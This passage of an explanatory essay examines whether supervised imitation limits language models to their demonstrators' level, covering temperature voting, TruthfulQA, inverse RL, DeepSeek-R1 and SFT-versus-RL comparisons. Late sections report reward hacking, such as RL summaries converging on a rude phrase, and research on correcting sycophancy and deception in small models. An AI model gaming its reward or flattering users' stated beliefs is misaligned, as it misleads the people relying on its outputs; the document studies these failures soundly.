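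Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested weaker models on tasks they were bad at. One was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The untrained models solved almost none of the puzzles. Chandra and colleagues had a larger model write many solutions, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned three small models on one group or the other:

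| Model | Trained on solutions with wrong answers | Trained on solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18% | 34% |

Training on correct solutions was about twice as useful. But models trained on the first group still scored between 16% and 21%, even though every solution in that group ended in a wrong answer and an exact copy would have scored zero. Many of the wrong solutions contained mostly valid steps, and a model can learn to try sensible combinations of numbers without learning the specific error in each solution. The kind of error also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer in which models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were sensitive to even a few logical errors that corrupted all the later steps.

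On MATH, a set of competition problems, models scored lower after training on correct solutions written by people than after training on solutions written by models. With the human solutions, Gemma 2 2B reached 17% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 19%, no better than they did before this training with four worked examples in the prompt. With the model-written solutions, both reached 23%. At most points in training, Gemma scored higher even with solutions whose final answers were wrong than with the human ones.

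Chandra and colleagues suggest that the human solutions were too unlike anything the small models would write themselves. The models' loss on them was higher at the start of training, and having a language model paraphrase them improved the results. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best test score from any point in a training run. Chandra and colleagues also fine-tuned no model larger than 9 billion parameters. Still, the human demonstrators had solved every problem correctly, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have scored 100%. Weak human answers therefore can't explain why a model trained on them scored only 17%.

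## How an imitator can beat the people it copies

The ceiling argument makes three assumptions: the model gives each answer as often as its demonstrators do, it copies their good and bad answers alike, and it copies what the demonstrators wrote rather than what they were trying to write. A model can beat its demonstrators if any of these assumptions is false, but it then needs something beyond plain imitation.

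| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sample at a low temperature | The model gives common answers more often than people do | Errors that differ from person to person |
| Select or label demonstrations | The model copies only the better answers | Reliable judgements of quality |
| Infer the demonstrators' aims | The model pursues the aim instead of copying the answer | A correct inference about the aim |

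### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose 40% of people choose the right answer to a question, and 30% choose each of two wrong ones. A model that copies these people perfectly is right 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, so the model is right 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09), or 47%, of the time. At 0.1 it is right about 90% of the time, and if it always takes the most probable answer, it is right every time. Lowering the temperature works like taking a plurality vote among the people it copies, which can give the right answer even when most of them are wrong.

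*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that copies its demonstrators perfectly can't beat the best of them when sampled at a temperature of 1, if they all answer the same questions equally often. If the model would beat the best demonstrator by always giving its most likely answer, it also does so when sampled at a low enough temperature.

The votes can all come from one person. Suppose an expert knows the best of ten options but picks at random half the time. The best option then gets 55% of the choices and each of the others gets 5%, so the most common choice is always right. Voting also works when each voter knows few subjects. If ten specialists each know a different tenth of the questions and guess among ten options on the rest, each is right only 19% of the time. But on any question, the right answer gets 19% of the votes and each wrong one gets 9%.

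Voting is less reliable for longer answers. If 40% of people give the right answer, split evenly among four wordings, and 30% give a wrong answer in identical words, the most common text is wrong. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so its effect depends on where the wordings diverge.

### Chess players rated below 1000

Chess suits this kind of voting because a move is short and a computer can judge it. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on game records from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A model lost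 a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, although elsewhere the paper gives a rating closer to 1450 for the first. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat the players it was trained on. The third model didn't beat its training players even at low temperatures.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined positions from 100 games by the first model. They used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each possible move:

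| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the sound move still gets the most votes.

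They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. But a player rated 1500 may lack ideas that a 2000-rated player has, and taking a vote among 1500-rated players wouldn't add ideas that none of them had.

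This explanation is plausible but rests on only three datasets. Stronger players also agree more often simply because they find good moves more often. A network this small, playing without a board, might not get much beyond 1500 whatever games it saw. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues say that their results show errors being removed and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

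### People who write about what they know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested whether voting works for factual knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about an invented world of people and places, which it couldn't have learned about in pretraining. The paragraphs were written by simulated experts, who each knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief in place of each of the others. After training on 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when sampled at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

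About 20 of the 100 experts agree on any true fact, while the other 80 split their votes among many false ones. Abreu and colleagues concede that real mistakes are rarely this independent, because people without expertise often share misconceptions.

Their second experiment therefore relied on experts writing more often about subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor has the reverse scores. On an equal mix of legal and medical questions, each is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the lawyer writes 80% of the legal answers in the training set and the doctor writes 80% of the medical ones. A model that imitates this training set perfectly is right 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.3, or 78%, of the time, even at a temperature of 1.

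The model is still right only as often as the answers in its training set, 78% of the time. But it beats both people, since neither could do as well across both subjects. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model was almost always right.

People choose their subjects when they write on the web, so pretraining probably benefits from this effect. Training on contractors' answers benefits less if the contractors have to answer whatever prompt comes next. Developers could restore some of the benefit by sending legal prompts to lawyers, or by letting contractors skip questions outside their competence.

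A model can also combine what different people know. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that each required two facts, and no single expert knew both. A Llama model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Describing the facts in more varied words raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right, because some expert had written about each step.

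### When most people share the mistake

Suppose that only 35% of people give the right answer, 40% repeat a popular falsehood and 25% give some other wrong answer. Lowering the temperature now does harm:

| Temperature | Right when 40% know the answer and the rest split evenly | Right when 35% know it and 40% repeat a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 21% |
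| Top choice only | 100% | 0% |

More demonstrators won't help if they are like the existing ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much n voters are worth when the correlation between any two of their votes is γ:

effective number of independent voters = n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more voters never raises that above ten. Despite the correlation, a large group's vote on yes-or-no questions still settles on the right answer if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. The vote fails on questions where a shared influence pushes most of the group towards the wrong answer.

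*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions meant to find "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the text a language model learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered "You smash a mirror," which is true but uninformative.

The best model tested in TruthfulQA was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. The main test used temperature zero, so the falsehoods were often the models' most probable answers. Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. A better imitator has a lower loss on human text, but it is also more likely to repeat superstitions that recur in that text.

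Part of the decline could come from small models saying less, because "No comment" counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model could avoid the question. Lin and colleagues wrote other questions that were phrased the same way but didn't involve misconceptions, and larger models did better on those.

Lin and colleagues first tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and removed those it reliably answered correctly, so the 58% isn't an estimate of how often models repeat falsehoods in ordinary use. They also didn't count how often each falsehood appeared in the training text, so the results don't show that most writers believed it. For example, a model asked about smashing mirrors may just be imitating texts about superstition.

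Newer models do much better. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human score on a revised version, which offers one true and one false answer. But the researchers also trained a simple classifier that never saw the questions, and it was right 68.9% of the time using only six features of the answers, such as their length and how often they contained a negative word. Since many of the questions are about misconceptions, the answer that denies something is often true. The paper cites an earlier study in which a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model reached 83% from the answer choices alone.

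Models may also score well on TruthfulQA because they have already seen the test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that it has leaked into training data. Current assistants have usually also learned from scored answers, so even a real improvement wouldn't show that imitation had overcome popular falsehoods.

Using several models as demonstrators doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

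Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Mixing the leading commercial models with open-weight ones (which anyone can download) gave the most independent information. Sampling one model repeatedly tends to reproduce that model's errors, according to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), so its answers can agree and still be wrong.

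### Copying only the better answers

Judging the demonstrations avoids the need for a majority, because training can then favour a good answer that few people gave. In the earlier example with an average reward of 0.64, 20% of answers were excellent, 50% adequate and 30% poor, with rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Here is what a perfect copy would score after different kinds of selection:

| Demonstrations kept | Share of the data | Average reward |
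|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 0.64 |
| All except the poor ones | 70% | 0.79 |
| Excellent ones, chosen by a perfect judge | 20% | 1.00 |
| "Excellent" ones, chosen by a fallible judge | 24% | 0.85 |

The fallible judge in the last row accepts 80% of the excellent answers and 10% of the others. Even with these errors, selection raises the average well above the demonstrators' own. If every contractor writes an excellent answer one time in five, a model that copies only those answers will beat every contractor by consistently matching, though not exceeding, their best work.

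Keeping only excellent answers could remove nearly all the hard prompts from the training data if people write most of their excellent answers to easy prompts. The model's performance on hard prompts would then depend on how well it generalised. The 1.00 in the table assumes that people write excellent answers equally often on every prompt.

Developers can instead keep all the data and put a label before each answer, such as "quality: excellent" or "quality: poor". The model learns a separate distribution of answers for each label, and the software supplies the "excellent" label when the model is in use. Weak answers can then teach the model about a subject without becoming examples of how to write. But the training data has no examples for a label better than "excellent".

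Programs can supply reliable labels for some tasks, as automatic tests did for Olmo 3's programming solutions. Labeling takes more work for other tasks. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that several methods for learning from imperfect experts require people to rank the demonstrations or assign confidence scores by hand.

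A label can also include a description of what was wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, attached short descriptions to each action in simulated driving and robotics tasks, covering the task's progress, whether the action was good and how to correct the movement. A language model learned to produce these descriptions from the situation and the action. The controller then learned to copy a small set of expert demonstrations, with an extra penalty for any action that made the expert's description less likely.

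Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on eight tasks. But their method uses poor demonstrations to get closer to good ones, so it isn't designed to beat the best. The penalty disappears once the controller matches the expert, and their guarantee covers only how far the controller can fall short of the expert. The descriptions also come from hand-written rules about features such as the distance to an object, and such rules are much easier to write for a robot arm than for a short story.

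### Working out what people were trying to do

A model can in principle beat even the best demonstrations if it identifies the demonstrators' aim and pursues it more effectively. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for behaviour that earns more of that reward.

T-REX, a 2019 method by Brown and colleagues, fits a reward to demonstrations ranked from worse to better, so that the reward agrees with the ranking. Suppose three players of a racing game cover 100, 200 and 300 metres. A reward that increases with distance fits the ranking and is also higher for 1,000 metres, which nobody demonstrated. But if the better players also stayed on the track longer, a reward for staying on the track would fit the ranking equally well, and an agent maximizing it might park the car on the track.

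People's behaviour also reflects limits on what they can do. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time. Their demonstrations were slow and jerky, although the arm could move smoothly in several directions at once. Ordinary imitation reproduced the slow movements.

Li and colleagues' method ignores which way the joystick moved and learns how close each situation is to the goal. In a demonstration of T steps, the situation at step t gets the score

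δ^(T − t)

where δ is between 0 and 1, so the score rises to 1 at the goal. The robot's reward for a movement is the increase in this score, and it learns by trial and error to earn more.

An earlier version of this idea gave low scores to situations that no demonstrator had visited, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues fill in those scores from the robot's own attempts. If the robot leaves a familiar situation 20 steps from the goal and, five moves later, reaches another familiar one 10 steps from the goal, the situations in between count as 18, 16, 14 and 12 steps away. The researchers decide which situations are familiar by repeating predictions with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the predictions vary.

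In a simple grid world, the expert could move only horizontally and vertically, while the agent could also move diagonally. Only Li and colleagues' method found the diagonal shortcut. In another test, a real robot arm took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object with ordinary imitation, and 12 seconds with their method. Li and colleagues call this ten times faster, though their figures give a factor of about eight.

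The inference was correct because the demonstrators reached the right goal and were slow only because of the joystick. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a definite goal state, and few writing tasks have one. A contractor might write a short answer because readers like short answers or because the shift is about to end. How to improve the answer depends on which reason is true, and the answer alone may not show that.

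### Inferring a reward from written answers

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models. The method alternates between training a reward model to score the demonstrations above the language model's own answers and training the language model to score higher on that reward model, without moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. Zeng, Liu and colleagues report that ChatGPT judged the resulting answers better than those from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on Reddit summaries and general conversation.

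Beating SFT doesn't mean beating the demonstrators, and the mathematics shows why the second is harder. For a reward r(x, y), the best language model under their penalty for moving away is

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y))

where p₀ is the starting model. Zeng and colleagues choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely under this formula. If the reward model can give every answer any score, the best choice reproduces the demonstrators' distribution exactly, so the ceiling returns.

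Suppose the starting model gives the three answers in the voting example equal probability. The reward that best explains people's choices is then the logarithm of each answer's share, and training the model on that reward reproduces the original shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. Doubling the reward raises the most popular answer to 47%, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. In the example with a popular falsehood, the falsehood would get the highest reward. Inverse reinforcement learning improves on voting only if the reward model learns a simpler rule that explains people's answers and also identifies better ones.

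*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes a related approach that trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own text. If the classifier is perfect and gives a text probability D of being a demonstration, D/(1 − D) equals the demonstrators' probability of writing that text divided by the model's. A developer can use this ratio to train the model to minimise the reversed KL divergence, KL(p‖q), which could remove some poor answers. But an exact copy is still the optimum, and a model that can't copy exactly may drop unusual good answers along with the bad ones.

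Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give their agent the task's reward, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from the expert's recorded behaviour. The agent learns from both the recording and the reward. It compares its own results with the expert's and relies less on the recording when it can do better alone. They report returns up to 130% higher than those of a standard RL method. The demonstrations mainly speed up learning, and the reward lets the agent improve on them.

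## Training on scored answers instead of demonstrations

An agent with access to a reward could in principle learn without demonstrations. Using a reward instead changes the training step less than one might expect.

Let q again stand for the demonstrators' probabilities and p for the model's. SFT changes the weights in the direction

E[∇ ln p(y | x)], with y written by the demonstrators (q)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. RL raises the expected reward, Σ p(y | x) · R(x, y). Because ∇p equals p · ∇ ln p, its direction is

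E[R(x, y) · ∇ ln p(y | x)], with y sampled from the model (p)

This is called the policy gradient. Both formulas contain ∇ ln p(y | x), the direction that makes the answer y more probable. In RL, the model writes y itself, and the formula multiplies this term by a reward.

Having the model write the answers is not enough by itself, and neither is adding rewards. If the model writes the answers but all of them earn the same reward, the average update is zero, because the probabilities must sum to one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to analyse SPIN, a method that contrasts demonstrations with the model's own samples, and proves that a simple version of SPIN has the same expected update as SFT. If rewards are applied to the demonstrator's tokens instead, teacher forcing remains. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li and colleagues)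 makes this point and writes SFT itself as a policy loss with a coefficient of 1 on every demonstrated token.

Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. Developers usually subtract the average reward, so that training makes above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely.

### Harm, variety and the model's own mistakes

For an answer of one word, the push on word v's score is p_v · (R_v − R̄), where R̄ is the model's average reward. In the *Avatar* example, "adventure" did 1 unit of harm and "musical" did 10, so let the rewards be 0 for "fantasy", −1 for "adventure" and −10 for "musical":

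| Word | Model A: SFT | Model A: RL | Model B: SFT | Model B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fantasy | +0.40 | +0.29 | +0.40 | +2.35 |
| adventure | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| musical | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.39 | −2.38 |

SFT pushes "fantasy" up equally in both models. RL pushes it up eight times as hard in model B, which makes the worse mistake, as in model A. RL also raises "adventure" slightly in model B, because a mild error scores better than that model's average answer.

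This works only if the reward measures harm. A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one treats a slightly wrong dose and a tenfold overdose alike, just as cross-entropy does. The reward is also usually a single score for the whole answer. If a 200-token answer about a medicine gets a low score because of one wrong dose, training lowers the probability of all 200 tokens, and the penalty becomes concentrated on the dose only after many samples.

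A reward can score every good opening to the story about the dog and the grasshopper equally, including those no contractor wrote, but it doesn't encourage the model to use more than one. Suppose good openings earn 1 and nonsense earns 0, and the model writes one good opening 50% of the time, another 40% of the time and nonsense 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9. Multiplying each answer's probability by the difference between its reward and that average gives pushes of 0.05, 0.04 and −0.09, so the most common opening increases its lead over the other good one. A model that always writes the same good opening earns the full reward and gets no correction, whereas cross-entropy on varied demonstrations would correct it. Most developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which at the optimum keeps the starting proportions among equally good answers, so it can't restore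 variety that SFT has already removed.

In RL, the model writes the whole answer during training, which removes the mismatch between continuing a demonstrator's text in training and continuing its own text in use. Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains RL's success with language models, because a model normally can't delete a token it has written. But it can still write a correction later in the answer and earn the reward.

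Whether RL teaches a model to guess depends on the scoring. Take the model that can narrow a founding date down only to 50 equally likely years. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing averages 0.02, so RL, too, teaches the model to guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing averages −0.96. In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, guessing beats "I don't know" on average only when the model's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). For a 9-point penalty, that threshold is 90%.

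### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the human ceiling

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argue that a model trained to replicate human reasoning can't do better than the human examples. To avoid this limit, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly after pretraining, without any SFT. For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked the results, and a second reward, with equal weight, checked the format. The number that multiplied each answer's gradient was

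A = (its reward − average reward of the 16)/(standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If rewards measure harm, dividing by the standard deviation is a problem. In the *Avatar* example, it would reduce the eightfold difference between the two models to less than twofold.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking its most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Its reasoning also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. In the middle of one algebra problem, it wrote "Wait" and went back over its steps.

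This is strong evidence that a model can improve at this stage without human solutions to copy. It doesn't measure how much such solutions would have held the model back, because the comparison is with the model before RL, not with one fine-tuned on human solutions. Imitation had also contributed earlier, during pretraining. Guo and colleagues say the pretraining text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. They credit this text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions that RL could then select from.

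DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the team began with SFT on thousands of conversational demonstrations and then alternated between RL and SFT:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
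| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The demonstrations clearly helped the model follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 never reached R1-Zero's score on the Chinese competition, which fits the claim that demonstrations can restrict reasoning. However, the team also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance. The factual score rose in both rounds of RL and fell in the second round of SFT, as expected if demonstrations teach a model to state facts it hasn't learned. But the score counts only correct answers, so a model that declined to answer more often would also lose points.

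### Does SFT memorise where RL generalises?

The best-known direct comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new rule written in the prompt. The other task was navigation through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. These are the scores under the new rules, in per cent:

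| Task | Before | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets described in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The results were similar when the rules stayed the same but the images changed. RL on black suits raised the score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT on black suits lowered it to 13.7%.

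Most of the gap between RL and SFT under new rules comes from the sharp fall in SFT's scores, since RL gained between 3 and 11 points. RL also relied on repeated attempts, with feedback from a checking program after each one. On the text version of the card game, it gained 5.99 points under the new rule with ten rounds of checking but only 0.48 with one.

A later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), attributes the collapse largely to frozen prompts in the training data and less to the loss. If every training prompt contains the same rule, a model can lower its loss without using the rule. When the instructions varied and the demonstrations included worked reasoning, SFT matched or exceeded RL on the paper's decision-making benchmarks. This shows how to improve SFT's generalization, but it doesn't explain why RL didn't collapse in Chu and colleagues' experiment, where it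 also trained on a single rule.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers a partial explanation in a simplified model with K methods for solving problems. After one training step, RL succeeds on new problems whatever mix of methods they need. SFT succeeds if each required method makes up at least 1/log K of the relevant training answers. With 1,000 methods and natural logarithms, that would be about 14%, though the theorem describes how the requirement changes with K, not a practical threshold. More data helps SFT by covering rarer methods.

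*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the training data, and proposes filtering it to close the generalisation gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) concludes that generalisation depends on the optimisation, the data and the model's ability, and isn't built into the objective. SFT can therefore generalise, but it seems to need more carefully chosen data than RL does.

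### When automated researchers could use only SFT

An experiment from August 2026 directly restricted the training objective. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test ways to correct faults in small models. The relevant runs targeted sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, defined here as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents couldn't use answers from a stronger model.

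They measured success as the share of "headroom" closed. On a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, that is

(score after training − score before)/(1 − score before)

so a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes 25%. The overall figure is the geometric mean across benchmarks.

| What the agents could use | Best result |
|---|---|
| SFT on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| SFT, with freedom to construct the data | 4.5% |
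| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The KL term trains the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. For example, the copy's prompt might contain only a question, while the prompt for the model in training also includes the user's opinion. Adding this term closed about two thirds of the gap between SFT with free data and the unrestricted run.

The best unrestricted method in the table was also a form of distillation, so the table does not show that RL is better than imitation. The teacher was a copy of the model whose internal activations the agents had pushed away from sycophancy. Copying a teacher's probabilities is still imitation, but it provides a target for every possible token instead of a single reference token. The results are therefore stronger evidence against training on single reference tokens than against imitation in general.

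The geometric mean also understates how well SFT did on some tests. On a feedback benchmark, the two SFT runs closed 41% and 37% of the headroom, but on ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy, they closed only 1.5% and 1.1%. Each condition had a single run, and Chen and colleagues didn't test these methods on a held-out benchmark. For deception in another small model, their best method used plain cross-entropy on the model's own answers and closed 82% of the headroom. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to training on preferences because preference training worked better.

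### Why RL should help at all

People's comparisons between answers can also train a model without RL. A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ and minimises

−ln σ( ln[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − ln[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)] )

where p₀ is the starting model and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, it falls to 0.223.

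Swamy and colleagues ask why anyone would train a reward model on human comparisons and then run RL, rather than train the language model on the comparisons directly. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the language model's own samples add no new human judgements. They prove that both methods produce the same model if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of rewards.

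In practice, the routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained two versions of Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, both using the same algorithm, DPO. One version learned directly from the human comparisons. The other wrote 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and learned from the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of data.

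Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the language model. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, RL has to search only among models that do well on simple rewards, while direct training searches among all models.

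If this explanation is right, RL's advantage should vanish when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point. The second measured quality with ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a stored reference. To predict that score, a reward model would need to have learned the reference, and a model that had learned it could copy it. The advantage disappeared even though scores still had room to improve, since another pass of direct training raised them slightly.

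The two tests support the explanation, but they cover only summaries, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that it has the least evidence against it. Neither version learned from demonstrations at this stage, so the gap shows the benefit of scoring fresh samples rather than the harm from imitation. The explanation still helps show how RL might exceed human performance, since people also often find judging easier than writing.

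### Marking the bad tokens directly

If the main fault of SFT is that it treats errors alike, scoring whole answers is an indirect way to fix this. Someone who reads "The company started in 1978" may know exactly which token is wrong, but in RL from comparisons they just choose another answer. A reward model then has to infer the reason for that choice, and further training has to attribute the error to the date. Annotators could instead highlight good and bad tokens in the model's own text, and training could directly raise or lower the probabilities of those tokens.

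Marking the bad tokens in a model's answers is a fair objection to the complexity of reinforcement learning, and it would work well for errors such as invented dates and names. But it doesn't support relying on imitation, because the marks are scores on answers the model wrote. It also works only when an error can be traced to particular tokens, and a story may be dull without containing a bad token.

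Minimising the log-probability of tokens marked as bad also needs care, because it pushes hardest on words the model has nearly stopped using. The loss pushes a token's logit down by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For "musical", the push is 0.61 when p is 0.39 and 0.99 once p has fallen to 0.01. Under RL, the average push on such rare words fades because the model seldom samples them.

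Poor human data is a problem for both comparisons and demonstrations. If annotators make random errors and pick the worse answer 27% of the time, the reward model should still score the better answer higher, by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Sampling at a low temperature can give imitation similar protection against random errors. Neither method removes a bias that annotators share. If most annotators prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher, and RL will train the language model to produce them.

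A similar doubt applies to the 2020 summarisation results. The labellers who judged the final summaries appear to have come from the same group whose comparisons trained the reward model, so RL's lead over SFT may partly reflect that group's tastes.

### Gamed rewards and missing successes

RL reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that exploit mistakes in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. When Stiennon and colleagues used RL to optimise too strongly against their reward model, the resulting summaries ended with the same rude phrase. SFT is less exposed to this failure because it imitates answers that people chose to write, even if some of them are poor.

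Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because of this risk. For general requests, they trained one on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that it wouldn't favour answers just for being long. They used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps because they had found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

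No program can check whether a story is good. The reward that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used for fiction measured whether a story was complete and differed from others, but not whether it was worth reading. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. Where they had no reliable reward signal, they relied on human-annotated demonstrations and ran RL for only hundreds of steps.

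Even a perfect reward doesn't help if the model never produces an answer that earns it. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 tries at a problem. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. If demonstrations raise the success rate to 10%, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 81%. Similarly, RL can't reinforce "I don't know" in a model that never writes it.

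Chu and colleagues saw this failure when they skipped SFT on the card game. The pretrained model wrote long, rambling replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer to score, and none of the RL runs improved. They attribute the difference from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to the starting model. Too much SFT also hurt. When they began RL from a heavily overfitted model, it kept applying the card values from training and never recovered under the new rule.
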